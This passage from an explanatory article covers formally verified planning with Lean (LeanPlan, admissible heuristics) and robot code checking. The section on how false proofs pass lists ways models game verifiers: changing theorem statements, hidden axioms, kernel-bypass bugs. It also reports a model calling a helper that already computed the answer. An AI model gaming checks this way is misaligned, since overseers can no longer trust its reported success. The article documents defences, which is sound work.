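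for all s and g: valid(s, g) → applicable(π, s) and satisfies(run(π, s), g)

Both parts of the conclusion are necessary because run(π, s) applies the effects of each action without checking its preconditions. With only the second part, a plan in which Bob tightens both nuts without leaving the shed would count as correct. The theorem doesn't require the plan to be short.

The solvers for all 13 domains passed the six small tasks, and ten of the solvers did so on the first attempt. The proofs were harder to produce. In the basic mode, the model writes the whole proof at once and can rewrite it up to six times. This worked for seven domains: Delivery, Ferry, Grippers, Heavy, Hiking, Logistics and Satellite.

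For the other six, the model replied that a complete proof was too complex to write in one go. The researchers then asked for a proof sketch, a list of smaller statements that together imply the theorem, some of them still without proofs. Lean checks the sketch one statement at a time, and the model repairs only the part that failed. This led to complete proofs for Blocksworld, Goldminer, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. These are some of the times, including writing the solver:

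| Domain | Mode | Model responses for the proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Basic | 3 | 9 minutes |
| Logistics | Basic | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Miconic | Proof sketch | 11 | 25 minutes |
| Spanner | Proof sketch | 36 | 49 minutes |
| Rovers | Proof sketch | 45 | 54 minutes |

Even in Spanner, where the strategy fits into three sentences, the proof took about 46 of the 49 minutes.

The remaining domain, Transport, has no proof. Its solver passed every test the researchers ran, including the easy and medium tasks from the 2023 planning competition. It may well be correct, since the researchers had earlier confirmed by hand a Python program for every domain here except Rovers. The strategies were therefore mostly known to be sound, and the experiment mainly shows that a model can now write the proofs. Earlier automatic methods could do this only for very simple cases, such as clearing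 one block or delivering packages with a single vehicle.

### Which tasks count as valid

The guarantee depends on the conditions. For Spanner, they include that the links never form a loop, every nut starts loose, the goal is to tighten all the nuts, and there are at least as many spanners as nuts.

If the conditions are too loose, the theorem is false. Without the condition on the number of spanners, for example, some valid tasks would have no solution. In Blocksworld, loose conditions could allow a starting state in which blocks rest on each other in a circle.

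Conditions that are too strict are harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds but covers fewer tasks. In the extreme case, the conditions contradict each other. For example, if they required Bob to start both at the shed and somewhere else, no task would be valid, and the theorem would hold for any solver. Checking that some ordinary tasks meet the conditions is an easy way to rule out such a contradiction.

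The conditions are difficult to write for some domains. Stein and colleagues left out Minigrid, which has keys and locked doors, and Visitall, in which a robot has to visit the cells of a grid, because it wasn't straightforward to specify which tasks can be solved.

A proof also doesn't make the solver check its input, so a user has to check the conditions separately.

### Estimates that are never too high

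*LeanPlan*, by Pereira and colleagues, provides a stronger guarantee, that no shorter plan exists. The model writes a heuristic rather than a solver. The heuristic estimates how many actions remain from a given state, and A\* search uses it to find the plan. A\* always continues from the state with the lowest total of actions so far plus estimated actions remaining. It returns a shortest plan if the heuristic is **admissible**, meaning it never overestimates. If the best plan has 8 actions but the heuristic estimates 12 more after the first step, A\* might return a plan with 10 actions before it explores the better route.

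Choosing a heuristic by testing, as earlier systems did, can't establish admissibility, because it concerns every state of every task. Let h\*(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from state s, and c(a) the cost of action a. A heuristic h is

- *admissible* if h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state s,
- *goal-aware* if h(s) = 0 for every goal state, and
- *consistent* if h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from s to s′.

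The last two properties are easier to prove, because each concerns only a single state or a single action. Together they imply the first. Suppose a plan goes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ with action costs c₁, …, cₙ. Using consistency at every step,

h(s₀) ≤ c₁ + h(s₁) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ + h(sₙ)

The last state is a goal, so h(sₙ) = 0, and h(s₀) is at most the total cost of the plan. This bound holds for any plan, including the lowest-cost one.

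#### A lift with three passengers

In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and every action costs 1. The model's heuristic is

h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|

Here W is the set of passengers still waiting, R is the set of those riding in the lift, and F is the set of floors the lift still has to visit. F contains the destinations of everyone in W and R and the floors where passengers are waiting, but not the lift's current floor. Each waiting passenger counts twice because they still have to get in and get out.

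Suppose the lift is at floor 1. One passenger is waiting at floor 2 and another at floor 3, both going to floor 4, and a third is already in the lift and going to floor 2. Then |W| = 2, |R| = 1 and F = {2, 3, 4}, so

h = 2 × 2 + 1 + 3 = 8

The best plan also has eight actions:

```
go to floor 2
third passenger leaves
first passenger boards
go to floor 3
second passenger boards
go to floor 4
first passenger leaves
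second passenger leaves
```

The heuristic is consistent because no action can lower it by more than 1. Moving the lift removes at most one floor from F. Boarding moves a passenger from W to R, which lowers 2|W| + |R| by 1, and leaving lowers |R| by 1. Boarding and leaving don't change F, because both happen at the current floor. At a goal all three sets are empty, so the heuristic is also goal-aware.

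The estimate can still be too low. If one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from 3 to 2, a lift at floor 1 has to visit one of those floors twice. The shortest plan has seven actions, but the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. A\* then explores more states but still finds a shortest plan.

#### Comparison with a leading planner

A coding agent running GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a heuristic and a proof for each of 13 domains, taking about 70 minutes and $17 per domain on average. A heuristic that always returns 0 is provably admissible but useless, so an automatic controller also compared each heuristic with Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans. The controller accepted a heuristic only if LeanPlan, using it, solved at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and explored fewer states on the tasks both solved.

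The new tasks had a limit of five minutes each:

| Tasks | LeanPlan | Scorpion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains (900 tasks) | 281 | 221 |
| Three newly invented domains (270 tasks) | 67 | 51 |
| Competition tasks with more objects than any training task (595 tasks) | 53 | 13 |

Much of LeanPlan's lead over Scorpion in the competition domains comes from Spanner. LeanPlan solved 72 of the 90 Spanner tasks and Scorpion solved 30, probably because LeanPlan's heuristic detects states with too few spanners left. Without Spanner, the totals are 209 for LeanPlan and 191 for Scorpion, and Scorpion did better in four of the other nine domains. The new domains weren't public before the experiment, so the model's training data can't have included heuristics for them. The agent ran only once per domain, and another run might produce a better or worse heuristic.

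The search is also written in Lean, with a proof that any plan it returns is valid. This makes it somewhat slower. When both planners used the same uninformative heuristic, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's, but LeanPlan solved 154 competition tasks to Scorpion's 157.

### Assumptions that a computer can check

LeanPlan's heuristics also rely on conditions, such as every passenger having exactly one destination. The agent chooses these conditions and writes them as code, which LeanPlan runs before each search. If a condition fails, LeanPlan does not use the heuristic. The conditions must accept every training task, so they can't contradict each other.

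These checks revealed a mistake in a competition benchmark. In Floortile, robots paint the tiles of a floor, and only one robot should stand on a tile at a time. The starting state of one training task listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could have moved there. Pereira and colleagues reported the mistake, and the organisers corrected it. A planner without such a check could have returned a plan that relied on the mistake, and VAL would have accepted it.

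The checks can also be too strict. They rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks, all from Cisterns, one of the new domains, which involves moving water between tanks. Scorpion solved one of the three. More varied training tasks might have prevented these rejections.

Neither system can prove that the PDDL matches the world. If a real path has a locked gate that the PDDL omits, the worker will get stuck halfway, even though the plan has a valid proof. The conditions and the goal could also be wrong, as in the solvable but incorrect task files in *Planetarium*.

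Some of LeanPlan's software has no proof of correctness either, including the part that reads the PDDL file and the compiler that turns Lean code into a running program. For the general solvers, the researchers argue on paper, not in Lean, that their translation preserves the meaning of the PDDL. LeanPlan also can't prove that a task has no plan, so when a search fails, it reports only that it found no plan.

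Ordinary programming has the same problem with incomplete descriptions of the goal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes two cases in which the verifier correctly accepted a model's program because it met the formal specification, even though it didn't do the intended work. One specification required too little. The other, for a problem about the area of a farm, included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model could call it instead of solving the problem.

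### How a false proof can pass

A model can also get Lean to report success without proving the statement that people wanted. The known ways fall into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed statement | The model adds an assumption or redefines a term, so the theorem becomes easier | Compare the final theorem with the original and forbid new notation |
| Hidden assumption | The proof relies on a new axiom or an unfinished step | List every axiom the proof depends on and allow only the standard ones |
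| Bypassed kernel | A bug or special command produces a success message without a full check | Rebuild everything from scratch and run a separate checker |
| Faulty original statement | The theorem was too weak or contradictory before the model saw it | Try it on known examples and have people read it |

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found hidden assumptions in proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs. They tested it on problems from a university mathematics competition, both by sampling whole proofs and by using a tree search to guide the attempts. Some of the proofs compiled and contained no visible placeholder for a missing step, but an audit showed that they still depended on one. These are the numbers of false proofs that the audit removed:

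| Attempts per problem | Sampling | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

More attempts led to more false proofs with both methods, which is expected when a search keeps anything that passes the check. Vamshi and Yang don't conclude that tree search itself causes more false proofs.

A bug in Lean may explain these cases. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three earlier false proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models to versions of Lean before 4.20, in which one command could report success without a proper kernel check. Lean's developers have fixed this, but Vamshi and Yang used version 4.15. The bug was in the software around the kernel, so the kernel itself had not accepted a false proof.

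Ammanamanchi and colleagues mainly studied faulty statements. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems altogether. The checks produced 4,833 findings, many of which were only warnings. A computer could certify the fault in 398 of them, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem is false. These totals count a fault once for each version it appears in, and about half of the certified faults come from a single collection.

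Many of the warnings concern arithmetic that works differently in Lean than on paper. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and division by zero as 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change its meaning without causing an error.

Such faults can raise or lower scores. Two models had solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, some statements had been too easy, and provers scored lower on the corrected versions.

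Both planning systems defend against the first three types. Stein and colleagues reject code that changes how Lean reads later lines, compare the final theorem with the required text, check the axioms, and recheck the finished code with a separate program. LeanPlan's controller ignores the agent's report of success. It rejects unfinished steps, new axioms, and a command that relies on the compiler instead of the kernel, then rebuilds the proofs and checks which axioms they use.

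The same defences matter during training, when a model would learn to write more false proofs if one passed. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan that writes Lean proofs and is trained with such checks. A program compares the structure of each submission with the original statement to detect changed theorems and invented axioms. When the model translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean, a language model also judges whether the meaning has stayed the same. This second check is meant to catch faulty statements, but the kernel does not verify its judgments, and they can be wrong.

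### Checking a robot's program before it acts

A robot often doesn't know its starting state, and it may not be able to undo a mistake. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents NeSyRo, a system that checks a program and collects missing information before the robot runs it. NeSyRo uses logical tools much as proof methods do, but it doesn't prove that the program will succeed.

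A language model first writes a specification of the task and a program. A solver, which is software that looks for violations of logical constraints, checks the program against the specification, and the model fixes any violations. NeSyRo then examines each step of the program, such as opening a drawer, and calculates

confidence = plausibility × feasibility

Plausibility is a language model's estimate of how likely the step is to work. Feasibility is 1 if a PDDL planner can find a plan that includes the step, and 0 otherwise. If the confidence is too low, the model writes a small program called a *probe* to find out more, such as whether the drawer is locked. The probe goes through the same checks before it runs. The model then rewrites the uncertain step using what the robot has learned.

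On a real robot arm that started with incomplete information, NeSyRo completed 57.5% of tasks and took 7 irreversible actions. Programs from Code as Policies completed 10.6% and took 53. Adding a language model that reviewed the code without running it reduced the irreversible actions to 29 but left the success rate at 10.6%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from collecting information. A solver that finds contradictions between a program and its specification still can't determine whether a drawer is locked. In simulation, Ahn and colleagues also tested Code as Policies with a logical solver but no probes. Across the conditions with missing information, success rates averaged 23% for Code as Policies, 25% with the solver and 63% for NeSyRo.

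A program can pass these checks and still fail when the robot runs it. The same model writes the specification and the program, so it can put the same misunderstanding into both. The planner relies on descriptions of the robot's skills that people wrote in advance, and it will approve a blocked step if the description leaves out the obstacle. Sensor errors can also go undetected. If the robot mistakes a glass cup for a plastic one, the program can pass every check and the robot can still break the cup.

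Physical precision is a separate problem. On tasks such as turning on a light before looking for something, the real robot succeeded only 20% of the time, even when it had all the relevant information from the start. It failed mostly because it couldn't press the switch accurately enough.

Even a full proof about a PDDL description may not hold on a robot, because it assumes that the starting state is known and that every action has exactly the effects described. If each action independently works as described 99% of the time, all 76 actions in the Spanner plan will work only about 47% of the time. A program that checks each result and retries failed actions could do better, but a proof about it would also need assumptions about the sensors. Li and colleagues make a similar point about tests, since even checking that a robot has lifted a pot depends on what the robot can observe.
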